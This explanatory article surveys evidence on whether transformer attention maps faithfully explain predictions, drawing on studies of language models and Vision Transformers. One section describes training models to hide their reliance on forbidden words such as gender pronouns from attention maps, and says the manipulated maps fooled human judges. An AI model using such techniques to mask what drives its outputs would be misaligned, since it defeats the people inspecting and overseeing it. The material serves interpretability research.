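A mask that fits the dog shows that the attention weights contain information about where the dog is, but not that the dog determined the output. DINO also makes no class decision for the mask to explain, because its training attaches no label to the class token.

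Suppose someone freezes DINO and trains two small classifiers on its class token, one to identify a dog's breed and one to detect snow. For a given photograph of a dog, both classifiers receive the same vector, computed with the same attention weights. The attention map therefore outlines the dog for both, even if the snow classifier relies entirely on the background.

The accuracy figures are another reason not to treat a better outline as a better explanation. The supervised ViT-S, whose masks barely beat the random baseline, classified 79.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. DINO's ViT-S/16 reached 77.0 percent after Caron and colleagues added a classifier trained with labels. The supervised model may rely more on the background, or it may use the dog in a way that its last-layer attention doesn't show. The overlap score is not enough to tell which.

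Chung and colleagues encountered the same problem when they compared heatmaps with marked regions in medical images. They warn that scores from this comparison can mislead, because a model may rely on a spurious clue outside the marked region, and a faithful map should then highlight that clue. They also warn that it is easy to cherry-pick both good and bad examples.

### "Attention is not explanation"

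Language researchers argued about attention before Vision Transformers existed. Most of the models in that dispute first process a text with a recurrent network, which takes the words in order and carries information from one to the next. A single attention layer then assigns each word a weight, sums the weighted word vectors and passes the result to a classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's answer, they should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked words by attention and by gradients, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.44 for film reviews and 0.07 for online posts about baseball. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, these averages rose to about 0.67 and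 0.79. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from mixing information between words before attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth.

Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to produce a different output. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random 100 times changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output of text classifiers within 0.01 of its original value. The difference was often close to the maximum possible. However, changing the weights did change the output for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words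 in the medical notes were decisive.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a text classifier's highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. On questions from Yahoo Answers, it did so in about 9 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent when they erased a random sentence. The highest weight was therefore informative, but in 84 to 90 percent of cases across four datasets, neither erasure changed the answer. Some of these cases don't count against attention, since several sentences can each reveal that a question is about sport.

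Their harder test erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's answer changed. For every model that combined information across words before applying attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without that step, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

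### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that produced them. A separate search for each text can find weights that no trained model would compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding an alternative doesn't make it false.

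"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed first checking whether a model needs its attention weights. Replacing them with equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. A map of the learned weights can therefore explain very little of the model's success on the news articles.

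Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original's answers while making their attention as different as possible. On film reviews, one of these models scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's point therefore still holds despite the objection, at least for that task.

But the adversaries' weights turned out to be less useful elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, then trained it to classify the texts. Its F1 scores were:

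| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights guided a second network much better than the adversary's did, so ordinary training puts real information about the words into the weights. But a word can be useful to the second network without having driven the first one's answer, and on long reviews the adversary answered just as well with weights that were a poor guide. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful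 account.

Some researchers still defend attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) argues that attention over the sentences of a legal case is a useful partial explanation, and tests this by removing the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

A developer can also produce misleading attention on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose "impermissible" words for each task, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training objective:

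$$R=-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the total attention on the impermissible words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 2.3 when those words receive 90 percent of the attention and 0.01 when they receive 1 percent. The model can therefore avoid the penalty by moving its attention elsewhere, even if it still uses the words.

One of their models was BERT, a transformer with a class token and 12 layers of 12 heads, the same numbers as ViT-Base. To prevent the impermissible words from passing information to the others, they blocked attention between the two groups. The last column below gives the impermissible words' share of attention in the head that attended to them most, before and after the penalty:

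| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 99.7% → under 0.001% |
| Gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% → under 0.001% |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 96.2% → under 0.01% |

The third task is the clearest example because the whole review was impermissible, and the model could only guess without it. The model classified about 91 percent of the reviews correctly, even though its attention suggested it wasn't using them.

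Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that simpler models avoided the penalty. A recurrent network copied information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. A model that couldn't do this made the impermissible words' vectors longer, so that a tiny attention weight still had a large effect.

They then showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. The students rated the manipulated highlighting at 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 for the original. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the attack can fool a careful reader.

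### Which arguments carry over to images?

The objection about mixing applies at least as strongly to Vision Transformers, because their patches exchange information in every layer. Consistent with this, Abnar and Zuidema found that raw attention tracked word importance well in a transformer's first layer but poorly in later ones.

The swapping experiments are harder to transfer. The recurrent models had a single set of attention weights between the words and the answer. ViT-B/16 has 144 attention tables and residual connections that bypass them, so replacing the weights of one layer tests only that layer's map. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test would still be informative. If accuracy holds up when the class token attends equally to all patches in the last layer, that layer's heatmap cannot be showing anything necessary for that accuracy. Serrano and Smith explicitly left multi-head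 attention and self-attention untested, so their percentages don't apply to images. A photograph also has the redundancy they noticed in text, because many patches show the dog and removing one rarely changes the answer.

The concern about deliberate deception applies most directly to Vision Transformers, because they compute attention in the same way as BERT. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the concern to image-text models by changing CLIP's explanation maps in a chosen direction without changing its predictions.

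Attention can also be uninformative without any manipulation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a word but sometimes used it anyway. Where failures were most common, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. A reader could not have told from these averages which answers would break the rule, although averaging over heads and layers could have hidden a single head that behaved differently.

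### People who use the maps

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps with three radiologists who looked for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) in 160 chest X-rays. The radiologists first diagnosed each case from the X-ray and a Vision Transformer's prediction, then again after seeing a heatmap. The attention-based maps followed Chefer and colleagues' rule, which weights attention by gradients, so computing them required a backward pass.

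The radiologists rated 47 percent of these maps useful, compared with 39 percent for Grad-CAM. But they recognised only three more cases after seeing the attention-based maps, 86 of 135 instead of 83, and did not improve with Grad-CAM. The three extra cases could easily be due to chance or to a second look at the X-ray, since the radiologists always judged it without the heatmap first. The advantage in the ratings came mainly from X-rays that the model had misjudged, where they found 45 percent of the attention-based maps useful, against 30 percent for Grad-CAM. These maps may have helped them notice the model's mistake or made its wrong answer more convincing.

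The maps did reveal a flaw in the model. In some X-rays they highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, instead of the pneumothorax itself. The radiologists said afterwards that this helped them understand the model's weaknesses. A score for overlap with the diseased area would have counted those maps as failures.

Diagnosing a patient differs from predicting what a model will do. Zhao and colleagues' test, in which people guessed CLIP's preferred caption, was closer to prediction, but there too participants always saw the heatmaps after a round without them. A fairer test would give one group real maps and another group maps unrelated to the model, then ask both to predict the model's answers on new pictures. Wollek and colleagues included random maps, but only for 10 of the 160 X-rays.

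### What "free" leaves out

Only someone who can run the model and read its attention weights can produce an attention map with little extra computation. Outsiders can't draw one for a commercial service that returns only a label or a picture. If a closed classifier returns a score, users can still hide patches one at a time and measure how the score changes, but they have to pay for 196 further requests per picture. Even with an open model, users may have to switch to slower code that stores the attention weights.

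Checking an attention map takes more computation than making it. The deletion test that Zhao and colleagues used on CLIP needs 100 forward passes per picture. At the speed Caron and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16, testing 50,000 photographs this way would take about four and a half hours, and hiding every patch in turn would take twice as long. Testing a sample of 1,000 photographs would take about five minutes, but the result would be an average for that model and that kind of picture, and the map for any one photograph could still be wrong.

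## What do attention weights leave out?

An attention head multiplies each patch's value vector by the attention weight on that patch and adds up the results. A heatmap of the weights therefore shows only one of the two factors. Consider a single head in the last layer that attends to three patches, and ignore every later step except the class score. If $g$ is the direction in which the class token must move for the "dog" score to rise, patch $j$ contributes

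$$c_j=a_j\,(v_jW\cdot g)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $W$ the head's slice of the output matrix. The bracket is the push that the patch would give the score at a weight of 1.

| Patch | Attention weight | Push at a weight of 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 |

Patch A is the brightest on the heatmap but contributes the least. Patch C is the dimmest, but its effect is almost six times as large as A's and counts against "dog".

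A patch's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. If patch A is hidden, softmax divides its share between B and C, which raises their weights to 0.67 and 0.33. The total then rises from 0.27 to 0.67, even though A's own contribution was small and positive, because A's weight has moved to the other two patches. A large weight on a patch with a value vector near zero can therefore matter, because it reduces the head's overall output.

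### Adding the length of the value vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of what each token passes on instead of its weight. For token $j$ with vector $x_j$, the corrected value is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. If the three value vectors in the table pointed exactly along or against $g$, the corrected values would be 0.07, 0.60 and 0.40. The ranking is now right, but the values omit the minus sign.

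Kobayashi and colleagues applied the correction to the language model BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ was 22 percent of the average length. In one head, the longest $f(x)$ was 13 times as long as the shortest.

The correction mattered most for tokens with little content. BERT gives large weights to full stops, commas and its separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but these tokens add little because their transformed vectors are short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports an older hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect, much as happened with patch A in the example. Common words also contribute less because their vectors are shorter. A word's rarity had a correlation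 of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model to match German words to English ones, picking either the highest weight or the greatest length, and compared the results with matches made by hand. Using lengths instead of weights cut the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 in the best layer and from 68.5 to 60.4 on average across all layers. Even with lengths, most layers were a poor guide to which words correspond.

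A vector's length is also an imperfect measure of its effect on the class score, because the length includes parts of the vector that don't affect that score. Two patches, or two heads, can pass on long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel.

### The path around attention

The residual connection carries a token's old vector past the attention step, and neither the weights nor the lengths above include it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens rather than from itself. They also included layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread. These are the averages for BERT:

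| What the estimate takes into account | Share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Weights, with rollout's equal split for the residual connection | 48.6% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

In BERT, about four fifths of each token's new vector comes from the token itself, though someone who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that almost all of it comes from the token's neighbours. Rollout's assumption that half comes from the token itself is also far off. In the earlier three-token rollout example, p1 led p2 by about 3 to 2 under the equal split. If attention contributes a fifth instead of a half, the lead grows to nearly 3 to 1.

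The 18.8 percent figure probably does not apply to the class token of an image classifier. Most words in the test passages were visible to BERT, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that it just reconstructs such words, which favours keeping a token as it is. A class token, by contrast, starts out the same for every picture and has to get all its information about the picture from the other tokens. Even within BERT, the share ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent. It was relatively high in the middle and later layers for masked words, which the model has to fill in from context.

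The feed-forward network doesn't move information between tokens, but it can change which source contributes most to a token. Suppose patch A has added 3 to one number in the class token and patch B has added 1 to another. If the network shrinks the first number to 0.3 and doubles the second, B's contribution becomes larger than A's without any change in the attention weights.

This effect is hard to measure because the feed-forward network is nonlinear, so its output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients to divide the output among the sources. They then compared the token-to-token maps before and after each step, scoring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. The feed-forward networks changed the maps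 by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, another language model. Layer normalisation changed them more, by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. The residual connection and normalisation around each feed-forward network partly undid its effect, so correcting for the network alone would overstate its influence.

### When a patch no longer stands for its pixels

Even a small amount of mixing adds up over many layers. If each of 12 layers replaced 19 percent of a token's content, only 8 percent of the original would remain.

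*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured the loss in BERT by computing how strongly each token's vector responds to small changes in each input word. The word at a token's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the total response after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. These numbers suggest much faster early mixing than the 18.8 percent per layer in the table. They differ partly because Brunner and colleagues measured the response to each other word separately and added up the results, while the 2021 study first summed the other tokens' vectors, which lets them cancel.

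A token's original identity survives better than its small share suggests. In the last two layers, a token's own word was still the largest single contributor in about 70 percent of cases. A linear conversion could also pick out the right word from the same text for 93 percent of last-layer tokens. A late token can therefore still be matched to its position, but a high weight on it may reflect information that came from other positions.

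For images, Schaffer and colleagues' test of individual patch tokens shows how little one can assume about a patch token in a late layer. The object's patches outscored the background in 98.4 percent of pictures for an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, but in only 6.4 percent for the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions that small parameter changes barely affect. The figure was 2.0 percent for the CLIP version with 16-pixel patches. In the next-to-last layer of one large DINOv2 model, the background outscored the object for animals, while other classes showed no clear tendency.

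Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a one-layer toy transformer can implement the best possible classification rule in infinitely many ways, some of which store the evidence at the object's position and others in the background. Good accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a patch token describes its own pixels. The researchers did not trace the reversals to attention, so mixing is only a possible cause.

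### Different weights, same output

Many different sets of weights can also produce exactly the same output, depending on the value vectors. If three patches have single numbers as their value vectors, 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, even though the first heatmap is brightest in the middle and the second is darkest there. The middle patch could have any weight between 0 and 1 without changing the output, as long as the other two share the rest equally.

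The same happens on a larger scale in ViT-B/16. Let $a$ be the class token's row of 197 weights and $V$ the table of value vectors, with 197 rows and 64 columns. A change $\delta$ in the weights leaves the head's output untouched if

$$(a+\delta)V=aV,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta V=0$$

This is a set of 64 equations with 197 unknowns, so at least 197 − 64 = 133 independent directions of change solve it. The new weights must also add up to 1, so the entries of $\delta$ must add up to 0. This extra equation leaves at least 132 directions. With 8-pixel patches there are 785 tokens, which leaves at least 720 directions.

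Brunner and colleagues, who gave this proof for language models, also accounted for the fact that weights cannot be negative. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so the weights can move a small distance in any of the 132 directions, until the first weight reaches zero. A very different map may be possible if a head spreads its attention widely, but if it puts nearly all its attention on one patch, most directions allow only a tiny step, and in the extreme case there may be no alternative map.

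The heatmap correctly records the set of weights the model computed, even though other sets exist. But the proof undermines the inference from "this patch received a high weight" to "the output depended on this patch receiving a high weight".

The head also could not have produced most of the alternatives. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the earlier proof does not account for where the weights come from. The weights are computed from queries and keys with 64 numbers each, which limits the patterns that a full table of weights can have. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables per review, and none met this limit. For a single photograph the restriction is tighter, because the keys are fixed and only the class token's query could vary. That query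 has 64 numbers, the same as the output, so a gradual change in the query will generally change the output too. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that attention weights can be non-unique.

### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting each row of weights into a part that the value vectors cancel out, so it doesn't affect the output, and a remainder, which they call effective attention. Every set of weights that yields the same output has the same effective attention. For the patches with values 1, 2 and 3 and an output of 2, the effective attention is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43.

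Making the weights unique has drawbacks. In this example, they no longer add up to 1, and the third patch now ranks first although it had the same weight as the first patch in both heatmaps. In other cases, weights can be negative or greater than 1, as Sun and Marasović (2021) note in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. The model also didn't compute effective attention, which is defined for mathematical convenience as the row with the smallest sum of squares that gives the right output.

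This correction does change what people would see in BERT. Sun and Marasović sorted attention tables by their visual pattern, including vertical stripes, which appear when many tokens attend to the same separator. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of tables with only vertical stripes fell from 27.9 to 11.5 percent with the correction. The separator lost its prominence on most tasks, as it did in the analysis of vector lengths. BERT's class token kept its weight, although it contributed little in the analysis of lengths, so the two corrections can give different results for the same token.

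Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention as an explanation with a version whose entries also add up to 1. The same three patches are a counterexample to their proof that these entries are never negative, a property that would make this version as easy to read as ordinary attention. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their method gives 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

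### One map for two animals

A photograph of an elephant and a zebra makes another omission visible. The model settles its attention weights before it computes any class score, so the map for "elephant" and the map for "zebra" are identical. The contributions are not, as these invented numbers for one head illustrate:

| Patch | Attention weight | Contribution to "elephant" | Contribution to "zebra" |
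|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Zebra | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it shows why the model preferred "elephant". The result is 2.5 for the elephant, −2.1 for the zebra and −0.2 for the grass. The zebra was a strong reason against "elephant", but the attention map makes it look like a weaker reason for it.

Attention rollout has the same limitation, because it only combines attention tables, whose entries are never negative. A method can lack negative values and still produce a different map for each class, although *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) attributes the lack of class-specific maps to the lack of negative values. Chefer and colleagues' rule, which multiplies attention by gradients, gives the two animals different maps but sets negative products to zero, so the zebra would simply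 disappear from the map for "elephant".

Filtering attention weights better cannot add the missing class information either. The 2025 study *There is More to Attention* runs rollout separately for each head, keeps only unusually high values and then combines the heads. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this improved the deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 (lower is better), and adding class gradients improved it further to 0.282. Attention alone was still fairly competitive, but each photograph had only one of four possible labels, which makes the test easy for a map that does not depend on the class.

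### What happens when image maps include the values

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, adjust each attention weight for what the layer does to the token. If $E_j$ is the token's vector before the value and output matrices and $\tilde E_j$ the vector after them, the weight becomes

$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\tilde E_j\rVert}{\lVert E_j\rVert}\,n_j$$

where $n_j$ is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. In their examples, raw attention often highlights background and misses the object, while the adjusted map centres on the object. They report that the full method, which also uses class gradients, outperformed earlier ones at outlining objects and in tests that remove parts of the picture. But $n_j$ compares a token with its own earlier direction, not with the direction that raises the class score. It is also always positive, so it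 could not reveal that patch C in the first example counted against "dog".

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) comes closer to the contribution $c_j$. Its method, BiCAM, combines the class token's attention, the value vectors and the gradient of the class score in the last few layers, and keeps both positive and negative values. A negative value means that a slight change in that direction would lower the score. It does not show the effect of removing the patch, which can be quite different, as with patch A. BiCAM can also soften the attention weights to make the maps more stable, but the softened weights are not the ones the model used.

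Other researchers use value vectors simply to describe a model. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) presents VECA, in which patches exchange information through a small set of learned "core" tokens. To show how the cores organise a picture, its developers plot the length of the weighted value vectors instead of the raw weights. These maps can show which patches supply information to each core, but they cannot explain a classification because they are not computed for a particular class.

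Once the values are included, the weights seem to add more in some cases than in others. They made little difference to Grad-ECLIP's scores on ImageNet photographs, but in Helbling and colleagues' tests on Flux, value vectors alone were much worse at locating objects than the outputs of attention. The tasks differ too much to show how much the weights add in general, but the second result is a reason not to discard them altogether.

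For models that reason over images and text together, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) computes its scores from the attention weights, the value vectors and the token vectors before and after each attention step. One forward pass supplies all of these, so including the values need not take much more computation than drawing an attention map. Comparing the image with the text takes three more passes, in which padding replaces the image, the text or both, to measure how much the model's error grows. The method then rescales the image scores to match the image's measured share. The extra passes therefore test how much the image mattered as a whole, but the order of its patches still depends on the scores from the first pass.

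## What goes wrong when attention heads are read one at a time?

ViT-B/16 has 144 attention heads, but many of the most striking attention maps each show only one. Showing a single head avoids the blur of averaging, but someone may have picked that head because its map looked good. Another head may undo its effect, or the model may work just as well without it. The head may also have several unrelated functions, of which the map shows only one.

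### Picking the head that looks right

Suppose that none of the 144 heads tracks the dog in a photograph, but each has a 2 percent chance of producing a map that happens to resemble it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one map fits is

$$1-0.98^{144}\approx0.95$$

Someone who looks through all the maps and shows the best one will therefore nearly always have a convincing picture. If they also choose among 20 photographs, they have 2,880 maps to pick from.

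Real heads are not independent. *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that some DINOv2 heads in the same layer group the patches in almost identical ways. If the 144 heads behaved like 40 independent ones, the probability of at least one lucky map in a photograph would fall to 55 percent. If they were all copies of one head, it would fall to 2 percent. The average number of lucky maps per photograph is 2.9 in every case, but the more alike the heads are, the more often these maps occur in the same photographs. A second head that also outlines the dog may therefore add little evidence.

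In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing attention heads in models such as LLaVA-1.5, which take an image and a text and answer in words. In both, they used the heads' attention maps to draw a box around the object described in the text. When they chose three heads separately for each picture, taking those with the most compact bright regions among the heads that attended strongly to the image, the box was correct in 67.4 percent of cases. With three fixed heads, chosen beforehand on other pictures, it was correct in 87.2 percent. A compact bright region can lie on the wrong object, so choosing the most compact maps for each picture often picked misleading heads.

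Choosing the head first and then testing it on new photographs removes most of this problem. A head with a 2 percent chance of a lucky match on each photograph would match on five new ones in a row about 3 times in a billion. But a head that always highlights the centre could pass the same test, because photographers tend to put their subject there. It therefore helps to compare the head's map for each photograph with its average map over many others.

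Some heads attend in much the same way whatever the input. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads. Removing the quarter of heads that attended over the shortest distances within a frame lowered action recognition accuracy by 43.6 percentage points. Putting those heads back with fixed attention patterns, the same for every video, recovered 56 percent of the loss. The value vectors still came from the current video, so the heads could pass on its content even though their attention maps contained no information about it.

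### Heads that cancel each other

Suppose two heads each give one patch a weight of 0.8. Their value vectors and output matrices turn a weight of 1 into +2 for the "dog" score in the first head and −2 in the second. Together the heads contribute

$$0.8\times2+0.8\times(-2)=0$$

The patch is bright in both maps, but it has no net effect through these two heads. Removing only the first head lowers the score by 1.6, and removing only the second raises it by 1.6, so even a removal test on one head can mislead about their combined effect.

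Training can produce heads with opposite signs. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) examined small transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples. When there were enough heads, each task could get its own pair, one positive and one negative. With fewer heads, one head was negative for one task and positive for another. The result can lie in the difference between the outputs of a positive and a negative head, which neither head's attention map shows.

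Heads in a large language model can also attend to the same word in support of opposite answers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, then whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched and supported "yes", while another did so when the two did not match and supported "no". A heatmap with "banana" highlighted could therefore come from either group. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the internal signals that determine where these heads attend, the answer changed from yes to no.

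### Heads the model can do without

Two studies of language models in 2019 showed that many heads can be removed with little harm. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a trained English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. When they removed many heads together, the translation model could lose about 20 percent of all its heads and BERT about 40 percent without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that.

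Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 heads from the encoder of an English-to-Russian model. Its BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100, fell by only 0.15 points. Unlike Michel and colleagues, they kept training the encoder as they removed heads. The heads removed last tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

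The sharpness of a head's attention map is an imperfect sign of the head's importance. In Voita and colleagues' models, heads that concentrated their attention were usually important, but the most important head in the first layer spread its attention widely and pointed towards the rarest words in the sentence. A head can also concentrate its attention without being important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found two equally concentrated heads in the first layer of a transformer for tables of data, but only one of them had a large effect when removed.

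Image models also have many heads to spare, especially in later layers. *SHViT* (2024) reduced layers of a DeiT model to their single best head and found much redundancy late in the network but larger losses in the early layers. Książek and colleagues removed most of the 144 heads from the ViT-Base version of DINOv2. They left the surviving heads unchanged and retrained the rest of the network to imitate the original. Accuracy on ImageNet was:

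| Heads kept | Chosen at random | Chosen during training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| 12 | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| 24 | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| 48 | 77.4% | 82.1% |

Even six random heads were enough for 62.5 percent accuracy after retraining, but that result depends on the retraining as much as on the heads. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) separated the two effects on ViT-B/16. Without retraining, accuracy fell as more heads were removed, and with retraining it largely recovered. The six-head result therefore shows that a network can learn to manage with six heads, not that the original network ignored the other 138.

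A head's importance also depends on which others remain. In one of Książek and colleagues' models, which had only 12 heads left, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 53.6 percentage points, and removing another lowered it by 31.3. No ranking of individual heads can fully capture this dependence. Yang and colleagues removed a random quarter of V-JEPA's heads 3,000 times and ranked the heads by the average damage. Removing the top quarter of this ranking led to a loss of 34.3 points, less than the 43.6 points lost by removing the short-distance heads. Many of the short-distance heads had seemed unimportant, but together they passed information across the frame in small steps.

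### Heads that take over

A removal test can also underestimate a head's contribution because other parts of the model compensate for the loss. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. Other parts of the model made up the other 2, perhaps because a later head now attends somewhere it previously didn't. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

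*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for every head of Pythia-1B, a small language model, over a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was incomplete, so removing them still had a small effect. Self-repair occurred even in the last layer, where no later attention or feed-forward step can compensate for the missing head. Normalisation can produce the effect there because it rescales what remains after a head's output is removed.

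Kamath and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to interfere with roughly 3 to 10 percent of its heads to stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads so that these couldn't adapt, they needed to interfere with fewer than half as many.

If removing a head doesn't change the model's output, the head's heatmap is hard to interpret. The head may have been idle, or it may have contributed to the original answer and other components compensated when it was removed. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns helps to distinguish these cases, though feed-forward networks and normalisation can still respond to the removal.

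### Several jobs in one head

A role that fits one set of pictures may be only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes three unrelated behaviours in a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that researchers had known for measuring line width. The head attended between line breaks, between the pieces of long words, and between the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports the view that they are distinct.

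A single attention head in an image model is likely to encode several concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that CLIP's heads have to, because CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads. If someone has only seen a head's maps for dogs, "the dog head" may be the wrong name for it.

### One job spread over several heads

The opposite arrangement is harder to detect. In attention superposition, a model uses its heads in overlapping combinations to do more jobs than it has heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a theoretical case with three tasks in two heads. A visual version could have one head that responds to ears and wheels and another that responds to ears and feathers. If each outputs 1 when it finds one of its targets and 0 otherwise, a feed-forward network can recover all three from the outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$:

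$$\text{ear}=(h_1+h_2-1)^+,\quad \text{wheel}=(h_1-h_2)^+,\quad \text{feather}=(h_2-h_1)^+$$

The plus sign sets negative results to zero. The two heads detect ears together, though neither is an ear detector on its own. The scheme works as long as wheels and feathers rarely appear together, because a picture with both would give the same outputs as a picture with an ear.

Several results suggest that language models do something similar:

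- *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an internal signal for being inside a question that starts with "Which", and three heads each supplied a substantial part of it.
- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention layers with many simpler learned units. About 25 percent of these units corresponded to several of the original heads.
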